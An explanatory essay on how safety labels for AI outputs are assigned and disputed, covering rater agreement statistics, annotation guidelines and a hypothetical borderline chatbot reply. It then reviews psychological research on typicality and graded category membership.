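# Graded category membership and borderline harm labels in AI safety datasets

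## What is a safety label, and what makes an output borderline?

A safety label is a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe", on either a prompt (what the user typed) or an output (what the AI system replied). Raters, who may be people or language models, assign the labels. Developers use the labels to train and test AI systems.

Raters agree about many outputs, such as working instructions for a bomb, but split over others. A similar split appears with everyday categories. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who all call a chair furniture will disagree about bookends, and they don't conclude that some of these people misunderstand the word "furniture". Safety datasets usually record whichever label gets the most votes. Whether an output that divides raters is a borderline case, like bookends, or one that some raters got wrong, like a sum, depends in part on how the labels are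 produced.

### From a prompt to a single label

*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 English prompts that almost any model ought to refuse. The team gave each prompt to 15 language models, once with an added instruction to be careful and once without, and collected 3,000 replies. Three trained raters labelled every reply as unsafe or not, using written instructions on what counts as unsafe. The team had revised these instructions over several rounds to resolve disagreements on edge cases. All three raters agreed on 2,750 replies, or 92%. They split two to one on the other 250, which received the majority's label.

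The final labels of those 250 replies do not record each reply's vote share, which is the proportion of raters who label it "unsafe". A reply with a vote share of one third gets the same final label as a flat refusal with a vote share of zero.

Larger datasets have the same parts. For *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), the chipmaker Nvidia had 12 raters label conversations with language models, with at least three labels for each. The dataset came to 34,248 samples, and agreement between raters was about 74%. Raters could choose "Needs Caution" when a text was ambiguous or lacked context, so that a gaming company could later count it as safe and the maker of a business product could count it as unsafe. In all their reported experiments, Ghosh and colleagues converted these labels to "safe" before training any model on them.

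Some datasets drop disputed items. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 51,000 items in 13 language settings, used five language models as raters, and kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed. They had deliberately written the replies to lie close to the line between permitted and forbidden, so it is odd that they removed the items that divided the models most. Even after this filtering, when ten human raters checked each item in a sample, their labels matched the models' labels only 81.6% of the time.

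Labelers may also have no guideline. For the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies without being given a definition of harm. Developers have used the dataset to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that in about 43% of the conversations they examined, the reply crowdworkers had preferred as harmless was itself harmful, only less so than the alternative. Such comparisons can rank two replies without establishing whether either belongs in the category "harmful".

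### What the labels are for

One use of safety labels is to score models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes AILuminate, an industry test that grades chat systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" by the percentage of their replies that violate its standard. The top grade requires fewer than one violation in a thousand replies, so a system that never produced anything plainly dangerous could still miss "Excellent" because of borderline replies that careful people would label differently.

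Developers also use labels to train filters, models that read a conversation and flag or block what they class as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues trained one on their majority labels. What a filter classes as unsafe matters commercially as well as morally. Drawing on their work at the networking company Cisco, Berlin and Swanda (2026) point out in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that customers switch off a filter that blocks too many legitimate conversations.

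Human labels are also used to check judge models. Because human rating is slow and expensive, researchers often have a language model, the judge model, score outputs instead, after comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, did this with 236 replies for their benchmark DiagSafe. They treated the human labels as correct, and their best judge matched them 95.34% of the time. In such a comparison, siding with the human minority on a disputed reply counts as an error, just as labelling a bomb recipe safe would. Vidgen and colleagues tested five automatic filters against their own majority labels, and the best was right 89% of the time. That leaves about 330 errors in 3,000 replies. The trained raters had split on 250 of the replies, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the errors were among those.

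### Agreement and chance

Raw percentages of agreement flatter raters when one label is much commoner than the other. Two people who call nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the amount by which two raters beat chance and divides it by the most they could have beaten it by:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

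Suppose two raters each label 100 replies, and each calls 20 of them unsafe. They both call the same 10 replies unsafe and the same 70 safe, so they agree on 80%. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, both would say "safe" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "unsafe" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for 68% agreement by chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater had called half the replies unsafe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

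Correcting for chance agreement makes a visible difference. Two of the judge models that Li and colleagues compared for DiagSafe agreed on 80.02% of replies when given only a general instruction to assess safety, but their kappa was 0.56. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI systems, a judge model and six human raters agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The human raters agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the judge.

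Kappa does not measure where disagreements fall. Tired raters who make mistakes at random across the whole dataset can produce the same kappa as careful raters who differ only on the hard cases. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, tries to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement. Kappa between its judge model and its human raters was 0.64, and it rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. The paper concludes that many of the differences came from borderline cases, but a rise of 0.03 is weak evidence for that.

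*Paved with True Intents* (2026) had raters place prompts on a four-point scale of harm, and two or more people rated 225 of the prompts. Agreement was concentrated at the two ends of the scale, with both raters choosing "completely harmful" in 23.9% of pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%. Those shares depend partly on how many extreme prompts were in the set. When the ratings were reduced to two labels, kappa was 0.55. The new two-way label differed for 27.5% of the prompts from the one in WildGuardMix, the public dataset they came from. This is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole, because the prompts were ones that a strong filter had apparently got wrong, and selecting them that way brings in both borderline cases and mistakes in the original labels.

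### Two ways to instruct a rater

How much raters disagree depends heavily on what they are asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of labelling, or annotation. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own views, much like an opinion survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set those views aside and apply a guideline, with the aim of encoding one policy consistently. They consider neither kind better in itself. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a company enforcing its content rules needs prescriptive annotation.

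To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.90% | 0.20 |
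| A question about criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The raters in the bottom row had a definition of hate speech and a question that discouraged personal opinion, yet surprisingly they agreed with each other no more than raters who were asked how they felt. There was also no systematic difference between the two groups in which posts raters disagreed about. Apparently, raters fill in a short definition with their own sense of the term.

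Disagreement between annotators also means something different in the two kinds of annotation. Under a prescriptive guideline, it is a fault to fix, because either someone misapplied the guideline or the guideline was inadequate. In descriptive work, it may be what the researcher wanted to find, but Röttger and colleagues admit that it may also be carelessness, and researchers can't tell which from the labels alone.

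A guideline detailed enough to settle the hard cases may be too long for people to follow. Berlin and Swanda wrote very detailed guidelines, with over 300 lines for harassment alone, and had human raters apply them to 392 conversations. Three raters disagreed on about 23 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech. For non-violent crime, a much broader category, they disagreed on 301 per 1,000, while three language models given the same document disagreed on only 84. Berlin and Swanda think that people cannot hold so much text in mind and fall back on intuition. This is plausible, and when they examined conversations where the human and model majorities differed, they found raters choosing a neighbouring category or reacting to alarming words without working through the rules.

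### A week without food

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly. The chatbot recommends smaller portions, more vegetables, a daily walk and enough sleep. It also suggests going a week without food to get started, and gives no warning. This is a partially harmful response because only some of its parts are harmful.

One rater labels the reply "safe" because the question was innocent, most of the advice is what a doctor would give, and a healthy adult who reads the whole thing will probably come away with better habits. This rater sees the missing warning as a flaw in quality rather than safety. Another rater labels it "unsafe" because a week's fast can injure people, someone who asks for *quick* weight loss is more likely than most to try it, and the four good suggestions don't make the fifth less dangerous. Both have read the reply carefully, but they disagree about how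 much one bad passage should count and how far a reply should protect the most vulnerable person who might read it.

Whether the reply counts as unsafe can depend on the guideline. The AILuminate standard from MLCommons counts medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation, so the reply fails. According to the AI Alliance's summary, the standard's self-harm category also covers encouragement of eating disorders, so the rater has to decide whether a one-off fast amounts to that. Vidgen and colleagues did not consider a missing warning enough to make a reply unsafe, so under their approach the label would depend on the fast itself. In DiagSafe, a reply is unsafe if it meets any item on a list of harms written for that prompt, unless an exemption applies, and usefulness is scored separately. If the list had an item for prolonged fasting, the advice about walking and vegetables would not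 make the reply safe.

A borderline output is one on which competent raters split, and whether they split depends on their instructions as well as on the text. The raters must be competent because some disagreement is only error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement that comes from misunderstanding the task, from vague wording in the policy, and from real differences in values. A rater who mistakenly labelled the user's question instead of the reply has not made the weight-loss reply borderline, but a majority vote counts that mistake the same as a considered objection. If three of five raters call the reply unsafe, it enters the dataset with the same label as the bomb recipe. BabelSafe's four-out-of-five rule would exclude it.

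### Two ideas of a category

These choices reflect two ideas of what a category is. On the classical view, a category has a definition that everything either meets or fails. A triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, so a figure with four sides isn't a triangle at all. On the other view, a category is a cluster. It has clear cases that everybody recognises and further cases that resemble them less and less, until people disagree about whether the word applies, and no rule marks where that happens. Furniture became a standard example through the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s. Two-way safety labels fit the classical view better, and so does the hope that a better guideline will end the disagreement. Berlin and Swanda hold that when two models from different companies read the same short definition and disagree about a conversation, the definition is incomplete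 and should be extended. Their 300 lines on harassment may be a nearly finished definition, or they may be what anyone would produce who tried to define furniture and kept finding borderline cases such as bookends. If harm is like "triangle", one more line in the guideline corrects whichever rater was wrong about the week without food. If it is like "furniture", the extra line creates a boundary where there was none, and raters will disagree again about the next reply, with a three-day fast and half a warning. Which kind of category harm is depends on how raters actually apply the word.

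## What did Rosch find, and does a poor example belong less?

The cluster view draws heavily on experiments that Rosch ran at the University of California, Berkeley. Before her, most psychologists and philosophers held the classical view, on which every member of a category belongs to it equally. Rosch found that people rank the members of a category from better to worse examples, and that these rankings predict people's performance on other tasks. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have disputed whether these findings show that a worse example also belongs to its category less.

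### Good and poor examples

In 1973 Rosch had people rate six items from each of eight categories by how well each fitted their idea or image of the category. People were quicker to confirm sentences of the form "A robin is a bird" when the item was rated a better example. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) extended the ratings to ten categories, including furniture, fruit, bird, weapon and sport, with 50 to 60 items in each. The 209 students who took part scored every item from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one).

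Her instructions affect what the scores mean. She told the students that some reds are redder than others, that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, and that the same holds for other kinds of category. Few people would refuse to grade items after reading this, so the students' graded answers are weak evidence on their own. She also let a 7 mean either that the item fitted the category very poorly or that it was not a member at all. A student who thought a telephone was a very bad example of furniture and a student who thought it wasn't furniture would both write 7.

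The students' agreement about the order of the items could not have come from the instructions, though. Rosch split the students at random into two halves and compared their average ratings, which correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category, where 1 would be a perfect match. The averages for students from the east and west coasts of the United States matched almost as well, at 0.92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave a rating of 1 to the item with the best average. But averages over a hundred people vary much less than individual ratings. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, the averages of two groups of 104 would correlate at 0.97 even if the ratings of any two students correlated at only about 0.24. So the order is stable for the group, but individuals may still disagree a good deal, especially below the top of the list.

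Typicality also affects which members of a category people name, and in what order. Someone asked to name fruits will usually start with typical ones such as apple, and typical fruits are named by more people than atypical ones. Rosch took her items from lists of such answers that Battig and Montague had published in 1969. She included every item that ten or more people had named and filled the remaining places with rarer answers.

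In other experiments from the 1975 paper, Rosch measured response times instead of collecting ratings. Participants saw a pair of words or pictures and decided as quickly as possible whether both belonged to the same category. When she gave them the category name two seconds beforehand, they responded faster to a pair of identical good examples, such as chair and chair, and slower to a pair of identical poor ones. The word "furniture" apparently brought to mind something more like a chair than a telephone. Rosch ran a further experiment to check whether participants were slow on the poor examples because they didn't regard them as members at all, and concluded that this was not the explanation.

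### Where typicality comes from

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) sought to explain why a chair is a better example of furniture than a telephone is. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that the things a word applies to need not all share a feature. They may instead be related like AB, BC, CD and DE, where each shares a letter with a neighbour but no letter appears in all four. Wittgenstein called this a family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis proposed that an item is more typical the more features it shares with other members of its category and the fewer it shares with members of rival categories.

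To measure the sharing within a category, they gave each feature as many points as there were items that had it, and then added up the points for each item's features. With an invented set of five items, the scoring looks like this:

| Item | Has legs | Made of wood | Padded | You sit on it | Holds things | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | – | 9 |
| Sofa | 3 | – | 2 | 3 | – | 8 |
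| Table | 3 | 3 | – | – | 2 | 8 |
| Bookcase | – | 3 | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| Cushion | – | – | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |

No feature belongs to all five items, and the bookcase and the cushion have no features in common. They are in the same family because both resemble the chair. The chair scores highest because its features are widely shared.

Rosch and Mervis then applied the scoring to 20 real items in each of six categories. They collected the features from 400 students, who had a minute and a half per item to write down whatever attributes they could think of. In four of the categories a single attribute was true of all 20 items, and in the other two there was none. Most of these shared attributes were useless as definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things. Yet the scores put the items in nearly the same order as the typicality ratings, with correlations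 from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Typical and untypical items had about the same number of attributes, but few other members shared the attributes of the untypical ones. The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because Rosch and Mervis had picked the 20 items to cover the full range from best to worst, and a wide range makes any relationship easier to see.

The same data may explain why people often insist that a category must have a definition. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. For fruit, the figures were 16 and 0. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars, trucks and buses will find many common features, and may assume that skates and elevators have them too. Rosch and Mervis report that people who heard about the study stayed certain that common attributes existed, even when they couldn't name one without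 a counterexample. A guideline writer who thinks mostly of bomb recipes could easily make the same mistake about harm.

The other half of the proposal is that typical members should have features with high cue validity, which means features that are useful for telling categories apart. A feature's cue validity is the number of times it occurs in the category divided by the number of times it occurs in all the relevant categories together. If a feature occurs in eight pieces of furniture and two things of other kinds, its cue validity for furniture is 0.8. The prediction was hard to test for a category as broad as furniture, because when Rosch and Mervis asked what something might be if it was not furniture, they got no consistent answers. They instead had another 400 students write down three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more its own category dominated the others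 that came to mind, with correlations from 0.67 for vegetables to 0.83 for furniture.

Rosch and Mervis also used pictures to test narrower categories, for which people can name contrasting categories. They collected 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Within each kind, the pictures that students rated as most typical again had the most attributes in common with the others, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Students rated chairs as less typical when they had more in common with sofas, stools or cushions (a correlation of −0.67), and cars as less typical when they had more in common with trucks, buses or motorcycles (−0.86).

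All of this evidence is correlational and concerns things people already knew. To test whether shared features can make an item typical, Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings. In one design, each of a category's six strings differed by one letter from the next, so the strings in the middle of the series shared the most letters with the rest. No letter occurred in all six. Ten students each learned a set built like the one below, with different letters for each student and the letters of every string in scrambled order. They sorted these strings and six others into two categories, and the experimenter told them after each answer whether it was right. Once they made no errors, they continued for 15 more rounds at speed and then ranked the strings by how well each fitted their idea of the category.

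| Strings | Family resemblance score | Errors while learning | Response time after practice | Typicality (higher is more typical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHMQB, HMQBL | 21 | 2.8 | 560 ms | 5.0 |
| XPHMQ, MQBLF | 19 | 4.4 | 617 ms | 3.4 |
| JXPHM, QBLFS | 15 | 5.5 | 692 ms | 2.1 |

The same pattern was stronger in a less regular design. When all six strings had equal scores, people found none of them reliably easier or more typical than the rest.

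In their last experiment, Rosch and Mervis took the strings with equal scores and taught them alongside a rival category that used some of the same letters. Students averaged 7.1 errors on the strings that overlapped least with the rival category and 12.6 on those that overlapped most, and they ranked the strings with least overlap as much more typical. In another set, some of the strings that shared the most letters with their own category also shared more letters with the rival. These two influences worked against each other, and the differences in learning and typicality were no longer significant.

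The letter strings are the best evidence that shared features produce typicality, since the experimenters controlled everything else. They also pose a problem for reading typicality as degree of membership. Membership in category 1 was all-or-nothing, set by the experimenters' list, and every student had learned that list perfectly before ranking anything. The students still ranked some members as better examples than others.

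These results don't require people to store a prototype, or summary, of the category, either. In the exemplar theory that Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978, people remember individual cases and compare new items with them. A stool counts as furniture because it resembles remembered chairs and tables, and typical items are quick to classify because they resemble many remembered cases. Rosch and Mervis said that family resemblance describes how categories are built, not how people mentally classify things. The choice between prototypes and exemplars matters little for the dispute over membership, because typicality depends on similarity in both accounts.

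### Odd numbers

A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one. This definition has no borderline cases, and no odd number is more odd than another. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's 1973 experiments with four categories of this sort (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure) alongside fruit, vegetable, vehicle and sport.

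People gave graded ratings to all eight categories, even rating some odd numbers as better examples than others. They were also faster to confirm that the better examples were members, just as with fruit. Armstrong and her colleagues then asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. These participants judged that odd number and the other categories of its kind are well defined, but still gave graded ratings when they then did the rating task.

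The people in that last experiment had just denied that some odd numbers belong less than others, so they can't have meant that by their ratings. If people give graded ratings both for categories with strict membership and for categories without it, we can't use the ratings to determine which sort of category fruit is. The experiment removes one reason for thinking that furniture lacks a definition, but it doesn't provide a definition, and Rosch's findings about fruit and furniture still stand.

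Armstrong and colleagues discuss a theory on which a concept has two parts, a core that determines what belongs and a separate procedure for spotting members quickly. Grey hair, for example, helps people spot grandmothers, but a woman is a grandmother because she has a grandchild. Typicality would then be part of the spotting procedure and give no information about the core. The theory fits their results, but they are not satisfied with it as a general account of concepts because they doubt that lists of features can describe most concepts.

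A later study suggests that the division between core and procedure is less clear. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, and that people often say a shape with three unequal sides is not a triangle. They made these mistakes even without time pressure and when they could state the full rule. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of the study, participants knew that only the last digit matters. Two of the three digits in 798 are odd, and participants seem to have gone by its resemblance to odd numbers instead of the rule.

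So typicality can affect which category people put a thing in, as well as how good an example they think it is. A divided vote, like a graded rating, can therefore come from a category with sharp boundaries. If ten people in a hundred call 798 odd, those ten are mistaken, and 798 is even, not odd to degree 0.1.

### Robins, penguins and a single scale

Odd numbers might be a special case, since arithmetic has definitions that ordinary words lack, but Osherson and Smith (1997) also made the objection using birds. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, yet both are fully birds, so both have a membership of 1. Membership and typicality must therefore be different measures, and Osherson and Smith inferred that different psychological processes lie behind them.

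They added that typicality has no upper limit, whereas degree of membership cannot exceed 1. A perfect apple that is also a perfect red is an even better example of a red apple than of an apple. If it is round and shiny too, it is a better example still of a round, shiny red apple, and one can keep adding adjectives in this way.

Kamp and Partee reached a similar conclusion from logic in 1995. If a tomato is a fruit to degree 0.5, then "this is a fruit and it is not a fruit" is half true in the best-known logic of degrees, where a statement joined by "and" is as true as its less true half. Most people would say it is false. Kamp and Partee preferred a method that leaves borderline cases undecided and then considers every admissible way of deciding them. The tomato is never both a fruit and not a fruit under any of these decisions, so the contradiction is false. An item's degree of membership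 is the share of decisions under which it counts as a member. If the doubtful heights for "tall" run from 170 to 180 centimetres, a man of 172 is tall on a fifth of the possible cut-offs, and his membership is 0.2. But a robin and a penguin both count as birds under every decision, so the robin's greater typicality would need a separate explanation.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, accepts that the two measures differ and denies that they need different sources. Take one quantity x, the similarity between an item and the category, and calculate two things from it:

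f(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

g(x) = eˣ

When x goes from 3 to 6, f rises only from 0.95 to 0.998, while g rises from about 20 to about 403. Like membership, f levels off at 0 and 1, whereas g keeps climbing, as typicality does. The variable x determines both completely, although someone who saw only the two outputs might suppose that they came from different processes.

Hampton illustrates this with a piano keyboard. Nobody calls the lowest notes high, people disagree about notes around the middle, and everyone agrees that notes near the top are high. Of two notes near the top, one is still higher and presumably a better example of a high note, though both are plainly high. Both judgments depend on pitch, whereas Osherson and Smith's reasoning implies that people must judge whether a note is high by something other than what makes it a good example. In the same way, a teacher can use one set of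 marks both to pass or fail students and to grade them. The robin and the penguin are like two notes near the top, since both are similar enough to other birds to be full members of the category.

The apple gets a different answer. Osherson and Smith held the apple fixed and kept changing the concept, from apple to red apple to shiny red apple. That shows that an object can always fit some more specific description better. For any one concept there may still be a most typical example. (Concepts such as "bully", where a more extreme case is always a better example, need separate treatment, and Hampton gives it to them.)

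Hampton challenges Kamp and Partee by asking where the order among borderline cases comes from. Men can be ordered by height, but fruits have no such scale. If a tomato gets a higher membership than an olive, something has to rule out decisions that count the olive as a fruit but not the tomato, and the obvious candidate is resemblance to typical fruit. That brings back the similarity their method was supposed to do without. Hampton can also explain why it is false that a tomato both is and isn't a fruit, since one person on one occasion draws a single line and the tomato can't be on both sides of it.

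On the narrow point Hampton is right: two measures can behave differently and still have a single source.

His reply shows that the same similarity could underlie both judgments. Whether it does has to be tested with data, such as the yes-or-no decisions about doubtful items that McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) collected in *Natural categories*. The reply also doesn't show that membership is graded. Membership could jump from 0 to 1 at a single point and still never fall as similarity rises. If typicality rose smoothly with similarity, people would still rate robins above penguins, as they do now.

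The function f approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either, so a penguin would never quite be a bird, and a mountain would be furniture to some tiny degree because mountains and furniture are both physical objects. Hampton finds this unacceptable and replaces f with a curve that reaches 0 and 1. The values in between are harder to interpret. Osherson and Smith asked what it could mean to say that something belongs to degree 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton answers that people could have asked the same about temperature before there were thermometers, and that a better understanding of how people judge similarity may supply a scale. His hope is reasonable, but the decimals have no agreed meaning until such a scale exists.

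A more serious problem comes from cases that Hampton explicitly sets aside. If typicality and membership both rise with a single measure of similarity, an item that is more typical of a category than another can't also be less of a member. But some experiments suggest that typicality and membership don't always rise and fall together. In one well-known kind of story, doctors give a horse black and white stripes, cut off its mane and train it to live in the wild in Africa, until it looks just like a zebra. Such changes can make an animal much less typical of its kind without changing which kind people say it is.

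Hampton could reply that people are using a richer similarity, one that includes an animal's origins and insides as well as its looks. He allows similarity to include causal knowledge, and says it makes little difference to his argument which version is correct. But the more that can count as similarity, the harder it is to find a result that would show the single-scale view to be wrong. The view also has trouble explaining judgments about even numbers. Only the last digit decides whether a number is even, and 798 and 400 both end in an even digit, so 400 must seem a better example for some reason that has no bearing on membership.

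### Asking about membership directly

If typicality ratings can't settle whether membership is graded, researchers can ask people about membership directly. Kalish (1992) argues in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* that earlier researchers had mostly failed to do this. They had taken typicality ratings as evidence about membership, and nobody could tell whether the results of memory tests and similar tasks reflected typicality or membership.

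Kalish had 19 students rate the same items twice, first for typicality and then for membership, after explaining the difference. To avoid pushing them towards graded answers, he used a scale with two absolute ends, "not at all a bird" and "completely a bird", separated from seven degrees in between. For comparison he included female, which he took to be all or nothing, and red, which is plainly graded. About 80% of the membership answers for female were absolute. Answers for animals and for man-made things such as vehicles and clothing were graded significantly more often. In about 40% of answers, students rated the penguin as a bird only to some degree, compared with fewer than 10% for the hummingbird.

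That last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a penguin is indisputably a whole bird. But Kalish warns against taking the answers at face value, because the typicality ratings showed much the same pattern. The students rated each item's typicality immediately before its membership, so the first judgment may have influenced the second. That influence can't fully explain the results, since for some items the students gave absolute answers much more often about membership than about typicality. For "female", the figures were 80% for membership and 46% for typicality.

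His other study avoided rating scales. Twenty students read about John and Jane, who have come across a strange animal. John says it is a bird and Jane says it isn't. The students judged whether one of them must be wrong or whether there was room for disagreement. If membership is all or nothing, some fact should settle the question. The students allowed very few disagreements over categories with clear definitions, such as even numbers, squares and triangles, and many over words like "friendly" and "tall". They allowed more disagreement over animals and man-made things than over the defined categories, but their answers varied by item. For example, 42% accepted a dispute over whether an animal was a lizard, and only 20% over whether it was a dog.

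Kalish cautiously concludes that membership in these categories may be a matter of degree. The studies were small, and they measure what people believe about their categories, which may differ from how they use them. The second result also has another possible explanation. In pilot work, many of the students who accepted a disagreement said that John and Jane might be using different criteria, with one judging by the animal's appearance, for example, and the other by its biology. Each set of criteria could give a definite answer, and the category would look graded only because people had not settled which set to use. Kalish also mentions that people in Malt's work expected experts to be able to settle some questions of this kind.

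A graded harm score could have any of these meanings. Suppose one reply explains how to build a pipe bomb and another how to forge a prescription. Both break the guideline outright, but raters might score the bomb higher because a bomb recipe is what they picture when they hear the word "harmful". A middling score for the reply that recommends a week without food could mean that it only partly belongs among unsafe replies, that it is wholly unsafe but an unusual example, or that it is wholly unsafe but the likely injury is mild. Hampton observes that concepts with a legal or economic role, such as "dollar" and "president", tend to get explicit definitions, and a company's guideline may give "unsafe" one too. Raters would still give graded scores in that case, as people do for odd numbers. It would help to ask separately whether a reply breaks the rules and how bad it is, but Kalish's students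 were asked separate questions and still didn't keep their answers distinct.

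## Why do people disagree about borderline members?

Typicality ratings did not settle whether a poor example of a category also belongs to it less. Yes-or-no judgments are a more direct test, because a person must decide whether bookends, for example, are furniture. Such judgments are also closer to what safety raters do.

### The same question a month apart

For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 Princeton students 540 item-category pairs, such as apple and fruit. The students decided whether each item belonged to its category, and did so again for all of them about a month later. A separate group of 24 students rated typicality on a scale from 1 to 10. Because different people did the two tasks, rating typicality could not influence the membership answers, whereas it may have in Kalish's study.

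Later papers often give the number of pairs as 492 or 482, because researchers removed some pairs after the experiment. Ten more students had marked pairs whose item and category merely overlap, and McCloskey and Glucksberg left every marked pair out of their published list, which has 492 pairs in 18 categories. Hampton later dropped the category "carpenter's tool", which had only ten items left (presumably because other trades use most of the same tools), and analysed the other 482 pairs.

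Everyone agreed that a car is a vehicle and an apartment isn't, and nobody changed their answer about either. For a parachute, which had an average typicality of 4.38, 52% of answers were yes, and 30% of the students changed their answer between sessions. Across all items, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed. Both figures were highest for items with a typicality of around 4, at 36% and 22%.

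Carelessness can't be the main reason the students disagreed, since careless students would misjudge cars about as often as parachutes. Ignorance doesn't explain much either, at least for familiar things. The students knew what a parachute is and does, and they still split almost evenly.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used these data to test a simple account of borderline items, in which people compare an item with their idea of the category and say yes when the resemblance is great enough. If so, a graph of yes-rates against typicality should form an S-shaped curve, flat near zero for items that hardly resemble the category, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. The data roughly fit this curve. After one correction for differences between the category lists, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in yes-rates.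 Part of that fit came from easy cases that any theory would predict, such as people not calling a car an animal. But when Hampton kept only the 324 items with yes-rates between 5% and 95%, the predicted and actual rates still correlated at 0.85.

Thirty-six items fell well off the curve. Fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality predicted, and more people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Hampton suggests that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality, and more to an item's underlying nature when they decide on membership. Orange juice and fever had higher typicality ratings than their yes-rates predicted, apparently because people associate juice with fruit and fever with disease without considering either a member. Unfamiliar animals such as the lamprey had lower typicality ratings than their yes-rates predicted, because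 people rate unfamiliar things as untypical, even if all they know about a lamprey is that it is a fish. Further ratings from 20 students in Chicago supported all three explanations.

Hampton accepts that the 36 items are evidence against the idea that typicality and membership both depend on a single scale of similarity. But these items make up 7.5% of the total, so a single scale is a good approximation for most everyday items. It works poorly when people know a technical fact that conflicts with appearances.

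### Does a stated purpose help?

Perhaps people disagree about borderline members only because the question doesn't state a purpose. A television may count as furniture for someone planning the look of a living room but not for someone planning the electrical sockets. If each person assumes a purpose and then applies a category with sharp boundaries, stating the purpose should remove much of the disagreement.

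Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested this with eight categories of 24 items each. Sixty students at the University of Chicago answered twice, three to four weeks apart. Twenty got no context, twenty got a technical purpose, such as tax regulations for furniture, and twenty got a practical one, such as a database for checking a department store's stock.

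The purposes made almost no difference. Minority answers made up 18.6% of the total without a context, 18.0% with a technical purpose and 17.1% with a practical one. Students gave the same answer on both occasions about 90% of the time in every group. The 1978 pattern reappeared in the middle of the typicality scale, where minority answers reached about 35% and self-consistency fell to about 82%. The experiment had more than a 97% chance of detecting a five-point difference in minority answers, so it would probably have detected a large effect.

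Hampton and colleagues considered that the students might have skimmed the scenarios, so they had 40 new students explain the scenario aloud and spend a minute thinking about how they would classify the items. Disagreement rose to 21% under the technical purpose and stayed at 17% under the practical purpose. When asked what they would base their decisions on, students in both groups tended to mention the item's characteristics and their own gut feeling.

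One combination worked as predicted. Students who sorted tools for the department store disagreed less than students without a context (17% against 21%) and were slightly more consistent. They seem to have pictured the layout of a shop and asked themselves which department would sell each item, so the context gave them an answer as well as a reason for asking. The raters to whom Röttger and colleagues gave a short definition of hate speech were in much the same position as the students given a tax regulation. They knew what the label was for but had not been told which borderline cases it covered.

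Letting people answer "don't know" doesn't make their judgments about concepts more consistent either. In *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012), adding this option made answers to factual questions more consistent over time, but not answers to questions about concepts. Someone who is unsure whether a parachute is a vehicle apparently won't always be unsure when asked again, so a third answer adds another boundary that people can draw differently each time.

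### A scale and a threshold

In Hampton's account, each person has a threshold for how similar an item must be to a category before they call it a member. Two people can agree on how much a parachute resembles a vehicle and still answer differently because one has a higher threshold. But a strict reading of the theory has trouble accounting for people who change their answers within a month. A person with a fixed threshold would give the same answer every time, and the theory doesn't explain why the threshold would have moved.

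Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, solved this by making each answer partly a matter of chance:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β − θ)))

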